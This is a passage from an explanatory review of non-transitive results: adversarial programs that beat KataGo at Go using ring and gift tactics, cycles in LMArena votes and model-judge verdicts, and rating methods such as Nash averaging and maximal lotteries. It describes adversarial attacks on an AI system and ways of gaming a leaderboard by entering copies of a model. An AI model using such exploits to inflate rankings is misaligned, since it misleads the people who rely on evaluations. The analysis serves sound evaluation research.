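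| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Ring with a small inner group | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | Crowded ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The gift attack is the only attack in the table that doesn't involve a ring of stones. KataGo gives up two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

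In each of the nine rounds of defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo lost only a few games in a hundred to all the earlier adversaries, but it did not beat the last one. A separate adversary, trained without access to the intermediate versions, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps but only 4% when it used 4,096, so the defence made new attacks harder.

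Tseng and colleagues used the vision transformer to test a possible cause. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that it learns a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which then fails on large rings. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, but the one that Tseng and colleagues trained from scratch, to about the level of the best humans, also lost to the ring attack. (Its training was short, which is why the adversary's share exceeds 100%.) *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a mixture of the two designs, which Tseng and colleagues describe as more robust but still vulnerable. Self-play now looks like a more probable cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn how to handle rings.

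The claim that an amateur can beat these newer adversaries is based on analysis rather than actual games. Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur would find the right defence almost every time, because capturing the small group inside the ring is enough.

Their results also contain a cycle among programs only. KataGo after nine rounds of defence beats the original adversary, the original adversary beats the June 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games, and the June 2022 version beats the defended one in 66%. That last result makes the defended program look about 115 Elo points weaker, although the defence removed a serious weakness.

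The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports a livestream in which Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said that people could now beat top Go programs by playing "dumb", even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start. Ke named no version and showed no match results, so his remark doesn't show that the trick still works on the latest KataGo. Shin's match doesn't show this either, because Shin won the second game by carefully protecting the initial lead.

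### The dispute over the narrow top

Wang and colleagues argue that if the spinning top described by Czarnecki and colleagues narrows towards the strongest players, match-ups involving a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive. They cite their non-transitive triangle as evidence against this.

KataGo may still be well below the narrow part, since "superhuman" compares it only with people, and nobody knows how far the best people are from perfect play. But this argument could be used to defend the hypothesis against any result unless someone says in advance how strong a player must be before the narrowing applies. It also fits badly with Czarnecki and colleagues' explanation of AlphaGo's success, which was that AlphaGo started high enough for self-play to suffice. KataGo is probably stronger than AlphaGo ever was, and self-play still left it vulnerable to an opponent that a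 novice can beat.

A second reply is that we learn little from an opponent tailored to one program about how strong players usually do against each other. I don't see the same difficulty with this reply.

KataGo's own versions rank in much the same order of strength however much search they use. Czarnecki and colleagues had also warned that a learning program trained only to beat certain opponents might find a very weak strategy that beats them. They cited the tricks people found against OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, and argued that cycles cause more trouble for learning programs than for human players.

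But what is usual depends on which players are in the pool. In the invented table without Exploiter, Nash clustering puts Strong in the first cluster and Middling in the second. With Exploiter, all three share one cluster, because the equilibrium uses each of them about a third of the time. The board-game samples behind the spinning-top plots contained only general search programs, so they could not have shown this effect. AlphaStar's training league included exploiters, and its plot still narrowed towards the top. However, AlphaStar's main programs had trained against those exploiters, whereas KataGo had never played against its adversary.

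If Go's strategies are sorted into layers so that none ever beats one from a higher layer, then KataGo, its adversary and the amateurs who beat the adversary must all share a layer, because they form a cycle. That layer must span an enormous range of ordinary playing strength. The cycle is still consistent with the weaker claim that strong players who prepare for a whole field of opponents seldom form cycles among themselves.

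### Cycles and the ideal player

Perfect play can still exist in games with such cycles. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that every finite two-player zero-sum game has an unexploitable strategy, if players may choose at random among their options. He showed that the highest average score a player can guarantee against every possible opponent equals the lowest average score to which an opponent can hold that player. If both sides take each role equally often, this score is 0.5, so nobody can beat an ideal player in the long run.

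The invented table shows how this fits with a cycle. A player who chooses Strong 32% of the time, Middling 33% and Exploiter 35% averages 0.5 against each of the three, although each alone loses at least 95% of its games to one of the others. Go is finite too, because its rules forbid endless repetition. Both players see the whole board, so an ideal Go player would not need to randomise, but the adversary's wins show that KataGo is not ideal.

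The ideal player doesn't always have the highest rating. In a pool full of people who always play rock, someone who always plays paper would be rated above the ideal player, who picks each of the three moves at random with equal probability.

A rising rating need not mean that a player is getting closer to ideal play. A program that moves at random has an exploitability of about 0.5. KataGo with 4,096 search steps is rated thousands of Elo points higher, but its exploitability is still at least 0.47. The fully trained adversary also does much worse against one of KataGo's earliest and weakest versions than against the latest. The team's Go expert thinks that the early version, like a human beginner, makes many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happen to save the ring of stones.

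Extra search also helps much less against the adversary than in ordinary play. Wang and colleagues estimate that an early KataGo network gains about 834 Elo points when its search grows from 1,600 to 80,000 steps, or roughly 490 for each tenfold increase. If that trend continued, going from 4,096 to ten million steps would add about 1,700 points. Against the adversary, that increase gained KataGo only about 460 points, reducing the adversary's win rate from 97.3% to 72%. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million steps, it still failed to find a winning move with a billion.

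Exploitability is also a limited measure, because it doesn't reflect how hard the best response is to find. Timbers and colleagues compared two strategies for Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker. One always folds, and the other comes from a standard training method stopped after seven rounds. Their exploitabilities are almost identical, at 1.00 and 1.01 on the paper's scale, but the second was harder to learn to exploit.

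Tseng and colleagues measure the computation needed to train a successful adversary. Between June 2022 and May 2024, KataGo's total training nearly doubled, from about 21,700 to 41,500 V100 days. The adversary's training rose from about 2,200 to 3,700 V100 days, staying near a tenth of KataGo's, but its win rate against KataGo with 4,096 search steps fell from 97% to 75%. The adversary's training figures are upper limits on the computation needed, since a better method of attack might need less.

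## Cycles in votes and judgements about language models

On a leaderboard such as LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, two language models answer the same prompt, and a person or another model picks the better answer. The models do not play against each other, so neither can exploit the other's weaknesses, and cycles cannot arise as they did between KataGo and its adversary. Cycles can still arise if the votes combine people who disagree or prompts that favor different models, if the judge is inconsistent, or if there are so few votes that chance reverses a result.

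### Combining prompts or voters that disagree

Suppose a judge with perfectly consistent standards scores three models' answers to three prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B on prompts 1 and 3, B beats C on prompts 1 and 2, and C beats A on prompts 2 and 3. Each model wins two thirds of its votes against the next, although all three have the same average score. A vote records which answer is better but not by how much, so A's two one-point wins over B outweigh its single two-point loss. A Bradley-Terry fit would give the three models equal ratings and predict a 50% win rate for every pairing instead of 67%. A separate ranking for each prompt would predict every result correctly.

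The columns could also be the scores of three voters with different tastes. This version of the example is called the Condorcet paradox, after the French mathematician who described it in 1785. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if voters rank answers at random, a cycle becomes nearly certain as the number of answers grows. Three voters can rank three answers in 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, so the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. Thirty answers can be split into ten separate groups of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 43%, and for 300 answers it is above 99%. But real voters don't rank at random, since nearly everyone prefers a sensible answer to gibberish.

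Voters on LMArena disagree to some extent. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) fitted a separate Bradley-Terry ranking to each category of prompts. Among four of these categories, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in two, and a version of GPT-4o and the later Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in one each.

Whether a cycle appears can depend on the mix of voters. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example with two groups of users, English speakers and Spanish speakers. In both groups, model 1 beats model 2 and model 2 beats model 3. Model 1 also beats model 3 among English speakers, but loses to it among Spanish speakers, whose votes therefore form a cycle. Every win rate is 80%. If English speakers cast 60% of the votes, model 1 beats model 3 with 56% of the pooled votes, and there is no cycle. If they cast 40%, model 1 gets only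 44% against model 3, and the pooled votes form a cycle.

In the actual LMArena votes that Khalaf and colleagues analysed, Gemini 2.5 Pro at least broke even with every other model, though it did noticeably worse on prompts in some languages. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) finds that GPT-4 beat every other selected model in an early Chatbot Arena dataset. A model that beats all the others can't be part of a cycle, but there may be cycles among the models below it. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) found a cycle among three small open models, GPT4All 13B Snoozy, RWKV-4-Raven 14B and ChatGLM 6B, in a dataset of 33,000 early conversations. The dataset covered 20 models, so each pair had an average of about 170 conversations, including ties. With so few, chance could easily have reversed one of the three results.

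### Model judges that contradict themselves

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use a language model as the judge. AlpacaEval, a popular test, has a judge compare each model's answers with a fixed baseline model's. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used AlpacaEval's instructions to test two judges. For each instruction, each judge compared three models' answers in pairs. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the judge's preferences.

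GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive for 4% to 8% of the instructions, depending on the models compared, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's for 21% to 23%. Coin tosses would give 25%, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not much more consistent than chance.

Much of this comes from position bias, a tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first (or second). A judge that always picks the first answer will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if it sees each pair in that order. Averaging over both orders removes the bias, but it leaves such a judge with almost no preference, so small fluctuations decide its verdicts. For more than 96% of the instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed at least one of its three verdicts when the order changed. Averaging made its verdicts slightly less transitive than showing the answers in a random order. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging reduced the number of non-transitive cases by 17% to 44%.

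GPT-4-Turbo's rate was also higher when the models were closer in quality, rising from 4.0% when the first model was clearly better than the second and the second clearly better than the third, to 8.5% when all three were about equally good.

Some of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive even when none of the three verdicts changed with the order of the answers, so position bias can't be the only cause. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge's unstated criteria can lead to rock-paper-scissors preferences between answers of similar quality. For example, if the columns of the Condorcet table stood for accuracy, clarity and style, a judge that picks the answer that is better on two of the three would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

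Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but made non-transitive verdicts more common. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found more non-transitive verdicts with step-by-step reasoning, although the reasoning made the judge more accurate. It also found that GPT-4o's verdicts were more transitive than those of the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Stronger judges may therefore give fewer non-transitive verdicts, but reducing such verdicts does not necessarily make a judge better.

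Averaging the verdicts over all instructions largely cancels out the contradictions. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models this way, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, and found no cycle in any of the 1,140 possible groups of three. The averaged table was not additive, however. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. In an additive table, GPT-4-Turbo would also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

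The ranking also depended on the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank whichever of the 20 models served as the baseline. In a strongly transitive table, every baseline would give the same ranking, apart from ties and chance. Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry ratings to the results. With a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964.

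### Why most violations involve ties

Some studies report higher rates because they count violations of transitivity that are milder than a cycle. Suppose three answers have qualities of 5, 4 and 3, and a judge only notices differences of at least two points. The judge calls the first two a tie and the last two a tie, but prefers the first answer to the third. Researchers count this as a violation because two answers that tie with a third should tie with each other, even though a single scale explains all three verdicts.

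Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, count a group of answers as non-transitive if it contains this pattern, or if A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, 15.2% of groups were non-transitive. Each group had four or five answers, which gives more chances for a violation than a group of three. The judge also saw each pair in both orders, and if its verdict changed, the result counted as a tie, so position bias produced ties. When the researchers used the judge's probabilities to break ties, the rate fell to 4.4%.

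*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures the size of a contradiction by the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent order, with ties allowed. In the example with qualities of 5, 4 and 3, changing one verdict is enough.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, separated the kinds of violation in a study from September 2026. Six models judged pairs from two collections of 200 texts. One contained school reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and the other contained student essays with human grades. If a verdict changed with the order of the texts, it amounted to a tie. These are the results for the reading passages, with violations as a percentage of all groups of three:

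| Judge | Cycle without ties | One tie | Two ties | Rank correlation with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.0 | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | 0.4 | 9.5 | 0.83 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 0.76 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.0 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.2 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.8 | 0.83 |

The rate of cycles without ties was 0.0% for every judge on the essays as well. Most violations involved two ties and one preference, as in the example above.

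The number of violations was a poor guide to how well a judge ranked the texts. Gemma-3-4B had by far the most, but its ranking agreed with the teachers' about as well as GPT-5.4-nano's did. Ministral-3-14B had the fewest, but its ranking was only the third best. Brocai and Becker explain that a judge that can't separate texts of similar quality may still correctly order texts that differ widely, and those pairs largely determine the ranking.

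Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, consistency on distant pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy. The correlation for violations was −0.61 and was not statistically significant. With only 12 points, the test could easily miss a moderate relationship, so violations may still partly indicate a judge's quality.

The 0.0% is consistent with the 4% to 8% that Xu and colleagues found for GPT-4-Turbo. Xu and colleagues counted even a slight leaning as a preference, whereas Brocai and Becker treated unstable verdicts as ties. The tasks also differed. Ease of reading is close to a single quality, while an answer to an open-ended question can be better in one respect and worse in another, which makes cycles more likely. Brocai and Becker warn that their results may not apply to leaderboards.

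### Tests for cycles in LMArena votes

In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) measured the cyclic part of a set of human votes from LMArena. After excluding ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes, 15,001 votes remained on 74 pairs among 32 models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the results table's squared size. To see what chance alone would produce, Xing generated 2,000 artificial sets of votes from fitted Bradley-Terry ratings. The cyclic part averaged 2.5% in these sets, and fewer than one in a hundred reached 4.2%.

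The result depends somewhat on how ties are treated. When Xing counted them as half wins, chance alone would have produced an excess this large about 6% of the time. The excess is also small. Once noise is accounted for, the best single ratings lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. For evenly matched models, this is a typical error of about two percentage points in the predicted win rate.

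As in the tables examined earlier, a cyclic part does not imply a cycle. Xing suggests that voters may notice differences in quality more easily for some pairs than for others. The log-odds would then no longer be additive, even if the majority always preferred the better model. But Xing acknowledges that pooling different prompts and voters could have the same effect, so the test doesn't identify the cause.

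A much larger analysis found one specific way in which the votes are not additive. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against other opponents implied only 60.3%. To measure the effect generally, they fitted

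log-odds(i against j) = k × (rating of i − rating of j),

where k is 1 for unrelated models. They estimated k at 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for two sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. A k of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%.

A likely reason is that closely related models give similar answers, so votes between them depend on the few details that differ. When the models are unrelated, differences in taste make the result less certain. The effect was in the same direction in a smaller set of votes from 2025, and pairs with more similar wording had more decisive results.

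This departure from additivity can't create a cycle, because k is always positive and the model with the higher rating remains the favourite. Bakshi and colleagues also compared the direct log-odds for each pair with the log-odds implied by the two models' results against shared opponents. For unrelated models, the votes were close to additive, and the direct figure was on average 0.99 times the implied one.

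They also tested how well different statistical models predicted votes they had held back from the fitting. Counting a tie as a third outcome, the average loss for Bradley-Terry was about 1.05, where lower is better. Giving each outcome a probability of one third would score 1.10, so individual votes are hard to predict. Allowing for cycles hardly helped. A method with four numbers per language model, which can represent cycles, reduced the loss by at most 0.0002 and did worse on pairs it had not seen. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' earlier finding that disc games did not improve on Elo for Chatbot Arena votes. Bradley-Terry did fall short on related language models, for which its log-odds were about 9% too close to even.

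Large or frequent cycles in these votes therefore look unlikely, but small ones could have gone undetected. Pairs in the main analysis averaged about 430 decisive votes, so chance alone would typically move a win rate by 2.4 percentage points. That is too few votes to detect a cycle in which three models each beat the next in 51% of votes. Such small margins are common among the top ten models on LMArena.

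### Inclusion Arena

Another way to compare sets of votes is the disc decomposition, which gives each player two numbers, u and v. In *Inclusion Arena*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) describe a leaderboard that collects choices from people using ordinary apps. At intervals during a conversation, the user sees two or three answers from different models and picks the best. They analysed 501,003 comparisons collected this way, covering 49 models.

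The Inclusion Arena researchers fitted one disc game to data from their own platform and another to data from Chatbot Arena, keeping only pairs with more than 2,000 comparisons. The values of v were close to 1 on Inclusion Arena, as in an Elo table, and more spread out on Chatbot Arena. The researchers conclude that their data are more transitive and better suited to Bradley-Terry ratings. They attribute this to prompts that come from real use.

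The spread of v is weak evidence of cycles, since it may only mean that some models are more consistent than others. The researchers do not report a count of cycles for either platform. Inclusion Arena also tends to match models with similar ratings, and their nearly even results provide little information about v.

If the difference is real, it may come from the users rather than the models. Joyland, an app for conversations with fictional characters, supplied 98% of the comparisons. People who use one app for one purpose are likely to agree with each other more than Chatbot Arena's visitors, who ask all kinds of questions, and more agreement would make the Condorcet paradox less likely.

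### When one number is enough to rank models

If cycles are few and small, a single rating can rank language models about as well as a more complicated method. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the ratings for related models, models moved by 2.2 Elo points on average, and none moved by more than 8. The order hardly changed, partly because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models.

Combining many votes also makes a ranking much more reliable than the individual judgements behind it. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) had eight model judges evaluate answers from 55 models. People had already voted on these answers, and each judge agreed with the human voter on the verdict (win, loss or tie) less than half the time. Yet the rankings built from the judges' verdicts correlated with the human ranking at 0.87 to 0.98.

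This supports using one number to sort a wide range of models, but it can't show that cycles are absent, since both rankings came from Bradley-Terry fits, which can't represent cycles. The gaps between ratings were less accurate than the order. The judges' ratings differed from the human ones by an average of 28 to 63 Elo points, depending on the judge. Using the size of the judge's preference instead of a plain win or loss reduced the error to 17.9 points, which is still large compared with the 26 points between first and tenth place on LMArena.

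A developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one should collect direct votes between the two. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within about 3 percentage points, and more votes would keep improving the estimate. Estimates from votes against other models stayed 2.5 points off regardless of the number of votes.

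## How the pool of opponents changes a rating, and methods that allow for it

A rating summarizes a player's results against everyone else in the pool. If the table is additive, one set of ratings fits every pair exactly, so the make-up of the pool doesn't matter. Otherwise, new entrants can change existing players' ratings even if nobody gets better or worse.

Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three players in a cycle. A beats B in 99% of games, B beats C in 99%, and C beats A in 99%, so all three have the same rating. Now suppose someone enters a clone of C, meaning an extra entrant that performs exactly as C does. B gains an opponent it nearly always beats, and A gains one it nearly always loses to. If each rating is the player's average log-odds, A falls from 0 to −1.15 and B rises from 0 to 1.15, which is about 200 Elo points each way. Elo ratings fitted to a round robin move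 less at first, but they keep moving as more clones enter:

| Number of Cs | A | B | Each C | Predicted chance that B beats A | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1500 | 1500 | 1500 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 1410 | 1590 | 1500 | 74% | 1% |
| 10 | 1132 | 1868 | 1500 | 99% | 1% |

Entering a second copy of C changes the ratings of A and B exactly as playing the first C twice as often would. Clones are therefore another way for ratings to depend on the schedule, and Hamilton and colleagues proved that this dependence exists for every table that is not additive. They add that such a table can have infinitely many different sets of final ratings, depending on the schedule. Many online platforms pair players with similar ratings, so the schedule changes whenever the ratings do, and the ratings may never settle.

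Clones can also distort ratings when there is no cycle. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of each agent, Elo predicts that A has a 78% chance of beating C. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to just over 60%, because the results against B now outweigh those between A and C.

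### Entering copies on a leaderboard

A company can gain from entering copies of its own language model even if the votes fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* for models with a real but uncertain chance of coming first. Each copy collects its own votes, so its rating has its own random error. If two companies have equally good models, each has an even chance of first place. If one of them enters its model twice, it has two of the three equally good entrants and a two-in-three chance of first place.

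Conditions on LMArena suit this tactic. Hays and colleagues report that a typical pair of models has only tens to hundreds of votes, and that the top model won just 58% of its votes against the 20th-ranked model. They also cite a test from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), in which identical copies of a model finished several places apart even though their confidence intervals overlapped.

Hays and colleagues propose that each company rank its own models in advance. If the votes contradict that order, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. For example, if a company ranks copy 1 above copy 2 and copy 2 scores higher by luck, both receive copy 1's score, so the second copy gains the company nothing. The most a company can gain from copies shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of votes per pair. This guarantee assumes that the votes follow the Bradley-Terry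 model, so it doesn't cover the kind of shift that C's clone caused above.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, looked for shifts of that kind in about 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models. For each target model, they searched for the other model whose copies would help it most, added ten copies of that model with identical results, and refitted the ratings. The targets usually rose by 1 to 7 places, and the largest rise was 15 places, from 19th to 4th.

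Real copies would probably have a smaller effect. The 55 models form 1,485 pairs with an average of about 70 votes each, so chance alone would typically move a pair's win rate by six percentage points. Fleisig and colleagues gave each copy the original's results, including the chance variation, then picked the most favourable original for each target. This procedure would move some models up even if the true table were additive. Real copies would collect new votes, so they would not inherit the original's luck. Still, a small shift can change a model's rank because the top models on LMArena have such similar ratings.

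Copies have a different effect when users choose the best of three answers. Bakshi and colleagues tested such choices with language models as judges and found that a near-copy takes votes mostly from the model it resembles. This shifted the log-odds by 0.10, or about 2.5 percentage points in an even match. A company that entered a second version of its model would therefore hurt the first.

### Nash averaging

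Balduzzi and colleagues designed Nash averaging so that clones would make no difference. It has four steps:

1. Convert the win table to log-odds.
2. Treat the table as a game in which two sides each choose a player, or a random mixture of players, and each side's score is the log-odds of its choice against the other side's.
3. Find the Nash equilibrium of this game. If there are several, take the one that spreads its choices most evenly.
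4. Rate each player by their average log-odds against the equilibrium mixture.

For A, B and C in the cycle above, the equilibrium uses each a third of the time, and all three have a rating of zero. When a second C enters, A and B keep their thirds, the two Cs share the remaining third, and every rating is still zero. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that adding any number of clones to any table leaves the ratings unchanged.

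In an additive table, the equilibrium uses only the best player, so each player's rating is their log-odds against the best. Adding weak players, however many, doesn't change anyone else's rating. The drawback is that the method ignores much of the data, such as results between two middling players.

It can also change ratings sharply when the results barely change. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82%, and A and C are almost even. If C beats A in 50.1% of games, the three form a cycle and all have a rating of zero. If A beats C in 50.1%, then A beats everyone and the equilibrium uses A alone. B's rating drops to −1.5, a fall of about 260 Elo points, while C's stays almost at zero, although B still beats C 82% of the time. Telling the two cases apart would take about a million games between A and C. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge these jumps. They prove only that the old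 equilibrium mixture remains nearly unbeatable after a small change, which guarantees little about the ratings.

Nash averaging also works for programs that never meet but take the same tests. In this version, one side of the game chooses programs and the other chooses the tests on which those programs do worst. In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to published scores for 20 players, including a human benchmark, on 54 Atari video games, then a standard test of learning programs. Researchers had reported better-than-human results on these games, but under Nash averaging the human tied for first place with the best programs. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the collection was biased towards games that suited the programs of the day. The tie is now out of date, since the program Agent57 outperformed the human benchmark in 2020.

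The method produces ties at the top because every player included in an equilibrium must have the same average against that equilibrium. The human's tie therefore shows that no program beat the human under some weighting of the games, but not that this weighting is sensible.

*Evaluating Agents* examined the weightings more closely, with eight programs on 54 games, and then again after adding a human and a player that moves at random:

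| Players | Tied for first | Games used, with their weights |
|---|---|---|
| Eight programs | A3C, Distributional DQN, Rainbow, Dueling DQN | Assault 36%, Boxing 29%, Breakout 26%, Venture 9% |
| The same, plus human and random player | A3C, Distributional DQN, Rainbow, human | Montezuma's Revenge 40%, Breakout 39%, Gopher 17%, Asterix 3% |

Each time, only four of the 54 games counted, and Breakout was the only one that counted both times. The result also depends on how the analyst rescales the scores. Without rescaling, Skiing would have received all the weight because its scores are large negative numbers. On AgentBench, a set of eight practical tasks for language models, the method used two tasks and gave 86.5% of the weight to online shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first. With these weights, GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo tied for first.

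### Alpha-Rank

Alpha-Rank, from 2019, replaces the equilibrium with a process of repeated takeovers. Everyone in a population starts with the same strategy. Occasionally a newcomer tries a different one, and if it beats the current strategy, the whole population switches to it. A strategy's rating is the share of time the population spends using it in the long run. In *Deviation Ratings* (2025), Marris, Liu and colleagues call this a mass rating, as opposed to one based on average scores.

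The number alpha sets how strongly the process favours winners. When alpha is very large, the population moves with equal probability to any strategy that beats the current one. In the cycle of A, B and C, it spends a third of its time on each. If a second copy of C is added, two strategies can replace A instead of one, so A lasts half as long each time. The shares become 20% for A, 40% for B and 20% for each C. Alpha-Rank can describe a cycle and applies to games with more than two players, but clones change its results. With a large alpha, it also needs accurate data on close match-ups, as Elo does when margins are strongly compressed.

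### Tasks as voters

*Evaluating Agents* proposes treating each task, game or prompt as a voter that ranks the competitors. Any voting rule can then combine these rankings. Because the rules use only the order within each task, nobody has to decide how many points in Skiing are worth one point in Boxing. However, a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

Voting theorists have studied for decades which rules have which properties. Three properties matter here: whether a rule always chooses a competitor who beats every other head to head, if there is one; whether it is unaffected by clones; and whether, when two separate groups of voters choose the same winner, the combined group always does too.

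| Rule | Chooses whoever beats all others | Ignores clones | Consistent when groups combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Borda count gives competitors a point for each rival ranked below them. Fleisig and colleagues point out that Bradley-Terry ratings in effect rank competitors by this count, which explains why both can be manipulated in the same way. Copeland's method instead counts how many rivals each competitor beats head to head.

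No rule that always names a definite winner can have both the first and the third property. Maximal lotteries have both by choosing the winner at random. The procedure resembles Nash averaging, but uses winning margins (wins minus losses per comparison) instead of log-odds. It treats these margins as the scores in a game, and each competitor's chance of selection is their probability in the game's equilibrium. On average, a competitor drawn from the lottery at least breaks even against any opponent. A computer can find the probabilities quickly, even for a large pool.

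A lottery identifies a group of winners but doesn't rank the rest. *Evaluating Agents* gets a full ranking by removing the winners and repeating the procedure, much as Nash clustering does.

All nine voting rules that *Evaluating Agents* tried on the Atari scores ranked the program Rainbow first, and they put all the other programs except A3C in the same order. The paper also ran a harder test on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation and alliances. It used each rule to rank the players from about 28,000 games, then used the rankings to predict the finishing order in the other 3,000. Copeland made the fewest errors and did significantly better than Elo, but the Borda count did worse than Elo, so whether voting improves predictions depends on the rule.

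### Three methods on one pentathlon

Here is an invented pentathlon, modelled on an example in *Evaluating Agents*:

| Event | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archery | Dana | Emil | Farah |
| Basketball | Dana | Farah | Emil |
| Cycling | Emil | Farah | Dana |
| Swimming | Farah | Dana | Emil |
| Tennis | Farah | Dana | Emil |

In five events, Farah finishes ahead of Dana three times and ahead of Emil three times, and Dana finishes ahead of Emil four times. The Borda count gives Dana 2 + 4 = 6 points, Farah 3 + 3 = 6 and Emil 1 + 2 = 3. Elo also ties Dana and Farah if each pair's order in an event counts as one game. The maximal lottery chooses Farah with certainty, since Farah finishes ahead of each of the others in most events.

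In this example of Nash averaging, first place scores 2 points, second 1 and third 0. The side that picks the events can choose basketball and cycling half the time each, which gives every athlete an average of exactly 1 point. No choice of events can keep all three averages below 1, because the scores in each event add up to 3. All three athletes tie, including Emil, who came last in three events.

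Now suppose a clone of Emil enters and matches Emil's performance in every event:

| Method | Before the clone | After the clone |
|---|---|---|
| Elo or Borda count | Dana and Farah tie | Dana wins |
| Maximal lottery | Farah wins | Farah wins |
| Nash averaging over events | All three tie | All tie |

The clone of Emil helps Dana because Dana beats Emil four times and Farah beats Emil only three times. Dana's Borda score becomes 10 and Farah's becomes 9. Dana has the top score against the field but is still not the favourite against Farah, the runner-up. The same pattern occurs in the transitive table that Elo misorders.

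### Lotteries for users who disagree

Like Nash averages, maximal lotteries can change abruptly. In the earlier example with English and Spanish speakers, model 1 beats both others among English speakers, while the Spanish speakers' votes form a cycle. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, the lottery always chooses model 1. At 49%, it chooses models 1 and 3 about 49.5% of the time each, and model 2 about 1% of the time.

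Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which allow for a range of voter mixes. The analyst divides the voters into groups and decides how far their shares might differ from those in the data. The robust lottery is the one with the best guaranteed result over all the mixes within that range. If the shares can't differ at all, it is an ordinary maximal lottery. If any mix is allowed, it is the lottery that does best when every vote comes from the group that likes it least.

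Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 37,109 LMArena votes from 2025, covering 23 models and prompts in four languages. The ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the most cautious robust lottery spread its choices over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes they had held back, the robust version improved the result for the least satisfied language group and modestly worsened it for the most satisfied. The gap between the lottery's win rates on the original and held-back votes also shrank, from about six percentage points to two.

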